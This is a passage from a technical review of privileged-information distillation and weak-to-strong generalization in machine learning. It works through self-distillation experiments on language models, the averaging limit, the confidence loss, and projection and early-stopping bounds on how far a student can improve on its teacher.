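The more positive results are modest. *Detection under Privileged Information* (Celik, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) applied these methods to security, where investigators often learn details of an attack that a detector could not have seen at the time. Privileged information reduced errors by up to 7.3% in classifying malware, 8.6% in detecting its network traffic and 16.9% in recognizing faces. These are relative reductions, so an error rate of 10% would fall to between 8.3% and 9.3%. Celik and colleagues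 also warn that using privileged information blindly can make detection worse.

### The averaging limit

There is a limit to what even a perfect teacher can pass on. Suppose that the student sees x, while the teacher also sees a hidden fact z. Let q_z be the teacher's probabilities when the hidden fact is z, and let q̄ be their average over all the values that z might take for this x. The student doesn't see z, so it has to give the same probabilities, p, in all of these cases. Since log(q_z/p) equals log(q_z/q̄) + log(q̄/p), its average loss splits into two parts:

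average KL(q_z ‖ p) = average KL(q_z ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

The student can't change the first part, and the second is zero only if p = q̄. So the student can at best learn the teacher's average over whatever the student can't see.

For example, suppose a hidden fact makes the teacher 95% sure of "yes" in half of all cases and 95% sure of "no" in the other half, and the teacher is right 95% of the time. The cases look identical to the student, so the best it can do is give "yes" a probability of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5%, or 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Its average loss is 0.49, and more training can't reduce it.

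If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, their average is the correct probability given only x. A student trained on enough true labels would learn that probability too. Privileged information can therefore help a student learn from fewer examples, but it can't raise the best score the student could eventually reach. This fits the shrinking benefit in the digit experiment.

The limit also explains the simulation results. When the teacher was given each example's distance from the boundary, its predictions depended only on features that the student also had, so averaging lost nothing. When the teacher was given features without noise, its advantage depended on the noise, which the student couldn't infer. The noise in that simulation was as large as the signal, and a short calculation shows that no classifier restricted to the noisy features could exceed 75% accuracy. When the relevant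 features differed between examples, the student couldn't determine which three features the teacher used.

Some methods reverse the divergence and minimize the average of KL(p ‖ q_z). The best student output is then proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities instead of their ordinary average. In the yes-or-no example, the answer is still 50% because the two options are symmetric, even though people often describe the reversed form as making a student commit to one option.

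The difference appears when one answer is tolerable in every case. Suppose the teacher gives "yes", "no" and "unsure" probabilities of 90%, 1% and 9% in half the cases, and 1%, 90% and 9% in the other half. The ordinary average gives "unsure" 9%, while the geometric mean gives it 32% and the other two answers 34% each. The reversed form penalizes a student heavily for any answer to which the teacher gives a very low probability in some cases, so it favours answers whose probability is never very low.

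Both results assume that the student is trained on many cases that look the same to it but have different hidden facts. But in a real training set, each problem usually comes with one solution. A flexible student can memorize each problem's solution and push its training loss below the limit without getting better at new problems.

### A language model that checks its own work

A language model can use privileged information without any special architecture, because the information can simply go into its prompt. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used this to make one model both teacher and student. They called the method on-policy self-distillation, where "on-policy" means that the student trains on text it has written itself. (Methods that use a smaller, separate teacher in this way raise other issues, which a later section covers.)

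The student first attempts a problem unaided. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, then receives the problem, a reference solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing itself. At each token of the attempt, it only computes the probabilities it would give to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The loss is the average over positions of

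KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's next-token probabilities)

Suppose the problem is to differentiate 3x² + 2x − 5 and the student has written "6x +". The student might give the correct next token, 2, a probability of 60%, while the teacher, with the worked solution in its prompt, gives it 99%. Training then raises the student's probability for 2 at that point.

Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which can either answer directly or "think" first in a long passage of exploratory reasoning. They got the best results when the student answered directly and the teacher used thinking mode. They also capped the loss for each possible token, because stylistic words, such as the connectives typical of reasoning, otherwise contributed much more to the training signal than the mathematics did.

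They mainly compared self-distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several attempts at each problem, checks the final answers and makes the successful attempts more likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, and if all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing. Self-distillation gives separate feedback on every token. It needed only one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems, with thinking mode on.

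| Model | Before training | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, after 100 steps | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The smallest model improved substantially, and the other two gained at most about three points. The "best" columns take the highest score on each benchmark during training, so they are biased upward. At a fixed 100 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 0.2 points. In one test with the smallest model, training with KL(teacher ‖ student) raised accuracy on one benchmark from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps, while the reverse, KL(student ‖ teacher), lowered it to 35.0%.

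*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) studied a different use, in which the privileged information comes from a stronger model. Companies often hide their best models' reasoning but not their actions. The teacher therefore saw the actions from one of the stronger model's successful runs, or a hint based on them, and the student had to do the task without either. The tasks included planning trips and handling customer-service requests.

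Their main method, π-Distill, trains one network as both teacher and student at once. It rewards the teacher for succeeding but penalizes it for behaviour that is unlikely under the student, because a hint can change the teacher's behaviour so much that the student can't follow it. π-Distill consistently outperformed the standard recipe of fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. Its training signal also included a reward for completing the task, unlike that of Zhao and colleagues' method. Hints can produce successes for the model to learn from on tasks where it would otherwise rarely succeed.

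### Is it the solution that helps?

Adding a solution to the teacher's prompt reveals the answer, but it also changes the prompt in other ways. For example, it shows the teacher careful mathematical writing, which might affect its predictions on any problem. Several studies in 2026 separated these effects by giving the teacher a solution to a different problem, or no solution at all.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) told the teacher that its worked example came from another problem. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) and *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests and also varied the teacher's thinking mode. The table shows their results, averaged over competition mathematics benchmarks, for Qwen3-8B students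 that answered without thinking. Scores are comparable only within a study, because the benchmarks and training settings differ.

| Study | Teacher's mode | Before training | Correct solution | Another problem's solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhinarta and colleagues | Thinking | 19.3% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 44.6% |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | Direct | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
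| Shrestha and Tessier | Thinking | 35.6% | 59.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Shrestha and Tessier | Direct | 35.6% | 59.5% | 67.6% | – |
| Ichihara and colleagues | Direct | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% | – |

The correct solution was not the best option in any row, and in two rows a solution to the wrong problem outscored it by at least eight points. So these gains can't come mainly from the student learning what the solution contains.

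With a thinking teacher, most of the gain seems to come from the thinking mode. The model in the first row already scored 63.1% with thinking switched on, so a student answering directly had a lot of existing ability to pick up. Adhinarta and colleagues found direct evidence of this in the students' answers, which were 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before training. The students had learned to think even with thinking switched off, and up to 70% of their answers contained a stray marker that closes a passage of thinking. Fine-tuning on the written solutions taught this more effectively, raising direct-answer accuracy to 50.0%.

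The evidence is less clear when both models answer directly. Adhinarta and colleagues found almost no gain, while the other two studies found large ones. Ichihara and colleagues tried to identify the useful part of the prompt by training Qwen3-4B with different worked examples in the teacher's prompt. Its average accuracy was 18.7% before training, 23.1% after training with the correct solution to each problem, and 26.1% with solutions to other problems. Using the same algebra example throughout gave 28.5%, and adding an error that changed the example's final answer gave 29.6%. But a trivial example, 1 + 1, reduced accuracy to 4.3%, and physics examples reduced it to 15.9%. The teacher seems to need an example of substantial mathematical work, but the example doesn't have to be relevant or even correct. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

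There is some evidence that showing the teacher a relevant solution helps the student a little. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote six versions of the privileged information for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. They compared teachers that saw each version with a teacher that saw no solution. With thinking on at test time, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points when the teacher saw no solution and 3.1 when it saw a polished one. The 1.3-point difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for six comparisons.

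Swapping in a solution of the same length from a different problem lowered scores by about two points, in contrast to the other studies. Midway through training, a second model, SmolLM3-3B, had gained two points more with full reasoning traces than with no solution, but by the end all of its versions scored below the original model. Shrestha and Tessier also found that the correct solution helped their two smaller models on some mathematics benchmarks when the teacher was in thinking mode. On science problems, it made the smallest model worse.

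Showing the teacher more detail doesn't always help the student. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with short hints that named a strategy, reframed the problem or gave only its category. The 1.7-billion-parameter model learned best when the teacher saw the full solution. The 8-billion-parameter model learned best when the teacher saw the name of a strategy, averaging 68.2%, compared with 66.7% for the full solution and 66.8% for the answer alone. The full solution changed the teacher's predictions most at every model size, so a larger difference between teacher and student doesn't mean better teaching.

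The averaging limit may explain this. A student can often recognize from the problem alone what kind of strategy to use, so it can learn to reproduce the effect of that hint. It usually can't infer which of several possible derivations the reference solution follows. This explanation is untested. The differences between hints are also small compared with the total gain from training, which was 4.5 points for the largest model even with the full solution.

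### Memorized problems and borrowed confidence

Privileged information can also make a student worse. Adhinarta and colleagues re-examined a related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), for programming problems. Its teacher sees one of the student's successful attempts along with error messages from failed ones. SDPO did better than GRPO in the original experiments, but those experiments used the same problems for training and testing, changing only some of the tests that the programs had to pass.

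Adhinarta and colleagues held out half of the problems for testing. After 200 steps, Qwen3-8B had improved by 23.1 points on its training problems but was 2.5 points worse on new ones. GRPO improved the same model by 3.7 points on new problems. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct lost 9.9 points on new problems. The Qwen3-14B student produced fewer distinct solutions to each training problem than one trained with GRPO. We would expect these results if students memorize the hidden information instead of learning to solve problems without it.

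The damage can extend to other subjects. Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one science subject lowered its average accuracy on the other subjects and on using software tools by 7 to 17 points, depending on the training subject. GRPO slightly raised that average in each case. When the training task was tool use, SDPO did not cause this kind of drop.

A subtler problem is that a teacher can pass on confidence it has only because it has seen the solution. Like a person who knows the answer, it doesn't need to stop and check each step. Adhinarta and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which teachers with privileged information rarely used words such as "wait" or "perhaps". Students trained on these teachers' predictions correct their own mistakes less often, reason more briefly, and are less accurate.

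Averaging doesn't prevent this. In the yes-or-no example, the teacher's confidence cancelled out because it favored yes in some cases and no in others. But if the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 2% whichever solution it has seen, the average is also 2%, even if an unaided student ought to stop and check far more often. The student can therefore learn to act as if it had the teacher's knowledge, even though it can't learn that knowledge.

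Zhang and colleagues found that self-distillation improved students when they wrote short, direct answers during training. When the students instead wrote long passages of thinking, the same teachers and solutions made them worse than the original model, for both Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B. This may explain why self-distillation seems to lengthen reasoning in some experiments and shorten it in others. A student that answers directly can pick up a habit of thinking from its teacher, while one that already thinks at length is more likely to be harmed by a teacher that doesn't check its answers.

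However, lost self-checking may not be the whole explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, every type of privileged information, including short answers, where training helped, made the teacher less likely than the student to use words such as "wait". Zhang and colleagues also tried removing or reducing the loss at those words for students trained on short answers, but the students used them about as often as before and their accuracy did not improve.

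## How much do strong pretrained models gain from weak labels?

In the privileged-information experiments, the teacher's advantage was access to information the student lacked. When a small model labels data for a much larger one, its only advantage is having trained on true labels for the task, while the student has learned far more in pretraining. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used this setup as a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

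### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small teacher on true labels and a larger student on the teacher's predictions. They split each task's training data in half so that the student learned from examples the teacher had not been trained on. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained before this fine-tuning. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

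There were three kinds of tasks. The language tasks were yes-or-no questions converted from 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and the teacher supplied soft labels. In the chess puzzles, the model had to give the best next move, and the label was the teacher's top choice. The third task used preference data from ChatGPT's development, and the model had to predict which of two replies a human rater preferred. Developers use such predictors, called reward models, to train chat assistants.

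Students outperformed their teachers in almost every combination of model sizes, but the size of the gain varied widely between tasks.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Larger student, same teacher | Most effective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 across some small gaps | PGR falls | Bootstrapping |
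| Preference data | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | No clear fall | Extra training on the text of the replies |

In the chess experiments, the models had seen many games in pretraining, so they could suggest a move without fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model did when prompted with the moves so far. PGR doesn't reveal this harm.

Burns and colleagues don't know why preference data gave such poor results. They also warn that the language results may be too optimistic, since text resembling these tasks probably appeared in pretraining, which could make the relevant ability unusually easy to draw out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to label photos for a newer vision model pretrained without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

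Another test suggests that the largest students needed very little from the labels. Instead of fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues put a few examples with the teacher's labels into the student's prompt. This worked poorly for small students, but for the largest it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on a whole dataset of weak labels. A few examples can show a model which question to answer, though they can't teach it much about ethics or science.

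### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

If the student already knows more than its teacher, it should sometimes overrule the labels. The confidence loss encourages this by adding the student's own answers to the training target:

loss = (1 − β) × CE(q, p) + β × CE(h, p)

As before, p is the student's prediction and q is the teacher's soft label. The new term h is the student's current prediction rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and β is its weight. (Burns and colleagues call this weight α, which here already stands for the teacher's share.) Cross-entropy against a soft label averages the penalty over the possible answers, weighted by the label's probabilities, so the loss equals cross-entropy against a single blended target, (1 − β)q + βh.

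Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 30%. With β = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its own answer. With β = 0.5, the target is 65%, which lowers the student's confidence but still favours "yes". When β is 0.5 or higher, no label from the teacher can make the target favour the answer the student rejected.

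A student trained this heavily on its own answers from the start might never learn the task. Burns and colleagues therefore began with β at 0 and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch counted as yes. This probably helps keep a student from reinforcing the same answer to every question, but it requires knowing how common each answer should be. The method is practical only for tasks with few possible answers, so it doesn't suit most text generation.

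For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and on many datasets the student came close to the ceiling. But smaller students did slightly worse with the loss, and it had little effect or did some harm on datasets where larger models scored lower even with true labels. One would expect this if the method depends on the student's own answers being better than the teacher's. The loss also made students copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which a later section examines.

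Simpler ways of handling bad labels were less successful. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the teacher was most confident helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Burns and colleagues also tried standard regularization methods, losses designed for noisy labels, and averaging the student's weights over training, but none gave a clear improvement. These were preliminary tests without much tuning, so they don't rule the methods out.

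### Smaller steps and more relevant text

In chess, student models learned well from teachers only slightly smaller than themselves but poorly from much smaller ones, which suggested a different remedy, bootstrapping. The smallest model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which then labels new data for the next, and so on up to the largest. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes, which split one large step into three smaller ones, and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

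Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. With direct training, accuracy eventually stopped improving as students got larger, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preference data. This makes sense because PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap between teacher and student widened, so there was little to gain from dividing the gap into smaller steps.

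For preference data, the most effective remedy was to train the student on the text of the conversations and replies before fine-tuning it on weak labels. This step used no preference labels and included even the replies that raters had ranked worst. It raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Also stopping the fine-tuning at the best point raised PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that point required true labels, which wouldn't be available in a real weak-label setting. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have contained useful information that the teacher lacked.

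### Replication with open models

EleutherAI's replication is an important check because OpenAI's models are not public. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to label data for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on the same language datasets and a few others. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. EleutherAI measured how often a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example, instead of measuring accuracy. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on one company's models or on one way of scoring them.

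The attempts to increase the gain were mostly unsuccessful:

- *Repeated relabelling.* The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement.
- *Other losses.* One variant penalized uncertain predictions, and another trained only on examples where the student was unsure. Neither was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.
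- *Probes.* These are simple classifiers that read the student's internal activations. EleutherAI used them to make predictions directly, to relabel the training data and to remove the 10% of examples on which they disagreed most with the teacher. All three generally did worse than ordinary training on the weak labels.

The confidence loss came closest to working, beating cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135). This doesn't contradict the original result, in which the loss helped a lot only with much larger students than EleutherAI tested. EleutherAI estimates that its two models correspond to sizes at which the loss made little difference in the original experiments too.

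EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-label training may already bring out nearly all of this student's ability on the tasks. That would explain why such different methods all added little. But these methods mostly rely on the same thing, the student's existing ability to recognize the right answer, so their results don't rule out other approaches.

### Learning to reason from a weaker reasoner

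A worked solution contains much more information than a yes-or-no label, including a way of approaching the problem that a student may be able to use even if the answer is wrong. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models. Their teachers had already learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The students, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, had no such training and learned by imitating the teachers' solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset.

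They compared these students with the same models trained directly with GRPO, and with models trained on LIMO, a set of high-quality worked solutions. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter student and its two teachers on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and training | MATH | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B teacher | 32.2% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| 1.5B teacher | 59.0% | 20.7% | 21.3% |
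| Student before training | 60.2% | 25.6% | 13.6% |
| Student, all solutions from 0.5B teacher | 52.0% | 16.3% | 26.8% |
| Student, correct solutions from 0.5B teacher | 69.2% | 29.3% | 36.4% |
| Student, all solutions from 1.5B teacher | 71.2% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Student, correct solutions from 1.5B teacher | 79.0% | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| Student, incorrect solutions from 1.5B teacher | 70.2% | 32.4% | 37.9% |
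| Student, LIMO solutions | 70.4% | 34.1% | 30.9% |
| Student, GRPO | 80.2% | 42.4% | 38.2% |

The paper's headline claim is that weak supervision recovers about 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. This figure comes from MATH, where the student that imitated the 1.5B teacher's correct solutions covered 20.0 of the 21.2 points between the teacher and the GRPO student. This is PGR with the GRPO student as the ceiling. Measuring from the untrained student instead of the teacher gives about the same result, because the two started with nearly the same score.

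However, selecting the correct solutions requires the true answers, which GRPO also uses. When the student trained on all of the same teacher's solutions, including the incorrect ones, it recovered only 58%. Even that result depended indirectly on the true answers, because the teacher's own reinforcement learning used them. The 94% is therefore good evidence for a faster way to use true answers, but weaker evidence about what a student can learn without them. Training took about a twenty-fifth as long as GRPO, using a teacher that other researchers had already trained.

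Imitating all of the 0.5B teacher's solutions lowered the student's accuracy by more than eight points on MATH and more than nine on OlympiadBench. The PGR on MATH was still 0.41 because the student finished well above its very weak teacher. Removing the incorrect solutions turned both losses into gains.

Even incorrect solutions from the 1.5B teacher raised the student's MATH score by 10 points. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues argue that the student mainly learns to work through a problem in steps. In support, they found that the 7B student scored 71.2% on MATH when taught by the 1.5B reasoner, but 67.2% when taught by a 32B model not trained with reinforcement learning, although the larger teacher was more accurate on some of the tests. Students of the 1.5B reasoner also wrote much longer answers to problems from one mathematics competition, with the 7B student's average rising from 883 to 1,546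 tokens.

Part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required form. Before training, the 7B student scored 14.1% on GPQA, a test of science questions with four options each. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the student often failed to give an answer in the required form, which even a poor teacher could correct. Across all five benchmarks, the student averaged 30.7% before training and the 1.5B teacher averaged 30.9%, so the much smaller teacher was about as accurate overall as the untrained student.

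Imitation looks much worse when the student can already reason well. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Feng, Gao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Training moved the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's on attempts the student wrote itself, which lowered its score to about 50%. But transferring only the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher raised the student's score to 63.1%. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), Park, Bae and colleagues report a similar limit for 8-billion-parameter students with 4-billion-parameter teachers. Students trained to match the teacher improved quickly at first and then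 stalled, while those trained with methods that use the teacher only as a guide improved further. A later section explains both alternatives.

The two kinds of experiment differ in both method and the student's starting point, so they don't isolate the cause. Still, a student that has never practised long reasoning can improve a lot by learning from a weaker model that has, while a student that already reasons better than its teacher can get much worse by becoming more like it.

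### Reinforcement learning with wrong answers

Unreliable rewards are another form of weak supervision. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO after replacing some correct reference answers with wrong ones. For each of these problems, they used the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so the reward encouraged a mistake the model was already inclined to make.

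Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answers wrong as with correct ones. Beyond that, the results depended on the model and the subject. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains even with 70% wrong answers, while Llama models got worse at 50%. A Qwen model also got worse at 50% on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong answers as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorizing whatever answers it was given.

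Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. To test this, they gave a small Llama model further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. It could then improve even when 70% of the answers were wrong. These errors were artificial, though, and a real teacher's mistakes may follow patterns that are easier to learn. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier findings that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones. A model that improves despite wrong answers may therefore be drawing on existing ability and learning little from the remaining correct answers.

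### The task matters as well as the gap

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student trained on human preferences improved more with a teacher of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller gap in capability between teacher and student may explain this, but the larger teacher probably also gave better labels, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The student's size mattered too, since the same experiments found larger gains when a 3-billion-parameter teacher trained a 7-billion-parameter student than when a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained a 3-billion-parameter one.

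Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the teacher fixed and making the student larger. This widened the gap in the same way on every task, but PGR rose on the language datasets and fell on chess, so the gap alone cannot account for both results.

Preference data remained difficult even when the teacher and student were fairly close in size. When Wen and colleagues compared AI agents with human researchers on chat preferences, the humans reached a PGR of only 0.23. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, a smaller size gap than in EleutherAI's replication, where every informative language dataset showed a gain. The agents scored much higher than the humans on the same data, so the humans' score was not an upper limit.

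Results also vary among tasks that require a series of actions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a weaker model's attempts at interactive tasks. The student consistently beat its teacher. The paper reports that the student recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert demonstrations, but also that the student beat that model in one setup on a task called ScienceWorld.

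A high PGR on one task is therefore a poor predictor of PGR on another, even with the same two models. EleutherAI concludes that developers need some labels more reliable than the teacher's to check whether the student has improved.

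## Why does a student not copy all of its teacher's errors?

Training on a weaker teacher's labels rewards a student for copying the teacher's mistakes, but most of the students that Burns and colleagues trained this way outperformed their teachers. In most theories of how this happens, the student learns more of what the teacher gets right than of what it gets wrong. The student may be unable to represent some of the errors, or its training may stop before it has learned them.

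### Learning as projection

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) analyses the case where the student can't represent some of the teacher's errors. It treats each model as a point, where the squared distance between two models is the average squared difference between their predictions. A student can reach only some of these points. For example, a model that predicts house prices without data on front door colour can't learn to overprice houses because their doors are red, even if its teacher does. Fitting the teacher's labels takes the student to the reachable point closest to the teacher, called the teacher's projection.

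The distance that remains between the trained student and the teacher's labels is the misfit. Charikar and colleagues prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

provided that the student can represent the truth and that its reachable set is convex. A set of functions is convex if mixing any two of them, in any proportions, gives another function in the set. This holds when training changes only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network. The teacher can be any function at all.

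The proof is short. Let g be the truth, w the teacher and s the student. Splitting the teacher's error at the student gives

average (g − w)² = average (g − s)² + average (s − w)² + 2 × average (g − s)(s − w)

The left side is the teacher's error, and the first two terms on the right are the student's error and the misfit. The bound therefore follows if the last term can't be negative. Suppose it were negative, and move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth. Convexity makes this new point reachable, and its squared distance from the teacher is

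misfit + 2t × average (g − s)(s − w) + t² × average (g − s)²

For a small enough t, the negative middle term outweighs the last one, so the new point is closer to the teacher than the student is. This is impossible because the student is already the closest reachable point.

A two-dimensional example is enough to show the effect. Suppose predictions can vary along two perpendicular directions, u and v, and the student can produce the correct predictions.

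| Teacher's error along u | Teacher's error along v | Teacher's squared error | What the student can represent | Misfit | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | u only | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | u only | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | u and v | 0 | 5 |

The three teachers are equally accurate, but their students end up with errors of 1, 4 and 5. The student copies everything along u and nothing along v, so its error depends on which direction contains the larger teacher error. A student that can represent both directions and fits the teacher exactly does no better than the teacher.

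The last row is a problem for a theory of why strong students do well, since a stronger model can usually represent more. Charikar and colleagues argue that strength should mean the quality of a model's internal representation rather than its size. In one experiment, they pretrained a two-layer and an eight-layer network on very little data, and the two-layer network learned the better representation. On this view, a strong student has features that make the truth easy to express and the teacher's peculiar mistakes hard to express.

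Misfit can also be a bad sign. Suppose that the teacher is perfect and that the truth has a component of size 2 along v, which the student can't represent. The misfit is 4, as in the first row, but now the student's error is 4 and the teacher's is 0. When Charikar and colleagues swapped their models' roles, so that the one with the better representation was the teacher, the misfit roughly equalled the accuracy that the student lost. To tell from the misfit whether the student has dropped an error or part of the right answer, we need to know whether the student can represent the truth.

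They also prove a version of the bound for a student that can nearly represent the true function and trains on a limited number of labels. If the best function the student can reach has an error of ε and it trains on n labels, the bound loosens by terms proportional to √ε and 1/n^(1/4). Both terms shrink slowly. An ε of 0.01 could loosen the bound by something on the order of 0.1, and halving the second term takes 16 times as many labels.

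### When the student could copy everything

Regularization can prevent a student from copying its teacher exactly, even when the student has the capacity to do so. For example, capping the total size of a linear student's weights keeps its reachable set convex, so the misfit bound still applies if the truth is within the cap. Suppose the student can represent both u and v but must stay within a distance of 3 from zero. The truth is (3, 0) and the teacher's labels are (3, 2), so the teacher's squared error is 4. The closest point to the labels within the cap is about (2.50, 1.66), with a misfit of 0.37 and an error of 3.02. The student's error is 0.98 lower than the teacher's, which exceeds the reduction of 0.37 that the bound guarantees.

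Stopping training early has a similar effect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in two-layer networks whose first layer computes fixed random features, so only the second layer learns. The teacher is a narrow network that fits the true function as well as its width allows, so its only errors come from having too few features. The student is much wider and trains on the teacher's outputs, with its second-layer weights starting at zero. If it trains long enough, it reproduces the teacher, errors included.

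The student can do better by stopping sooner because, as in self-distillation, gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones. By time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−dt) of a pattern with strength d. Suppose the truth is a pattern of size 1 and strength 1, and the teacher gets it right but adds an error of size 0.5 in a pattern with strength 0.01. The teacher's squared error is then 0.25.

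| Training time | Share of the truth learned | Share of the teacher's error learned | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.135 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0006 |
| 20 | over 99% | 18% | 0.008 |
| 100 | over 99% | 63% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 0.25 |

Unlike the student that can represent only u, this student can represent the teacher's error and would eventually learn it. It does better only because the truth is easier to learn than the error.

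The example is too favorable to the student, because real teachers also make errors within the strong patterns. In the random-feature setting, these errors limit how much the student can improve on the teacher. Suppose the truth is a single pattern of squared size 1 and the teacher's squared error is δ. The teacher's function is the projection of the truth onto what its few features can represent, so it contains only 1 − δ of the true pattern. The shortfall of δ contributes δ² to the teacher's squared error. The remaining δ − δ² lies in other patterns and depends on which random features the teacher happened to have. A student that stops training at the ideal time could filter out all of this remaining error, but it would still have the shortfall, so its squared error would be δ². A teacher with an error of 0.01 could therefore produce a student with an error of about 0.0001 at best. Medvedev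 and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, in which the student's error is at best about the square of the teacher's.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show when a student can reach this limit. They derive formulas for the error of an infinitely wide student at any stopping time. The derivation uses idealized Gaussian features, and their results for standard ReLU networks assume that the formulas remain accurate. Simulations matched the formulas closely. Suppose the inputs have D dimensions, the true pattern is quadratic, and the teacher has D³ features. The teacher's error is then proportional to 1/D and the best student's to 1/D². With 100 dimensions, and ignoring constants, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0001.

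The student learns the true pattern after a training time proportional to about D³, and by about D⁴ it is copying the teacher's errors. If it stops before D³, its error stays large even if the teacher is nearly perfect, and if it trains past D⁴, it has no lasting advantage over the teacher. Different parts of the true pattern may also need different stopping times. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the truth is mostly of degree two with a faint part of degree four. By the time the student has learned the faint part, it is also copying the teacher's degree-four errors. The teacher's error in this example is proportional to 1/D³, and the best student's is proportional to 1/D⁵ instead of the 1/D⁶ that squaring the teacher's error would give.

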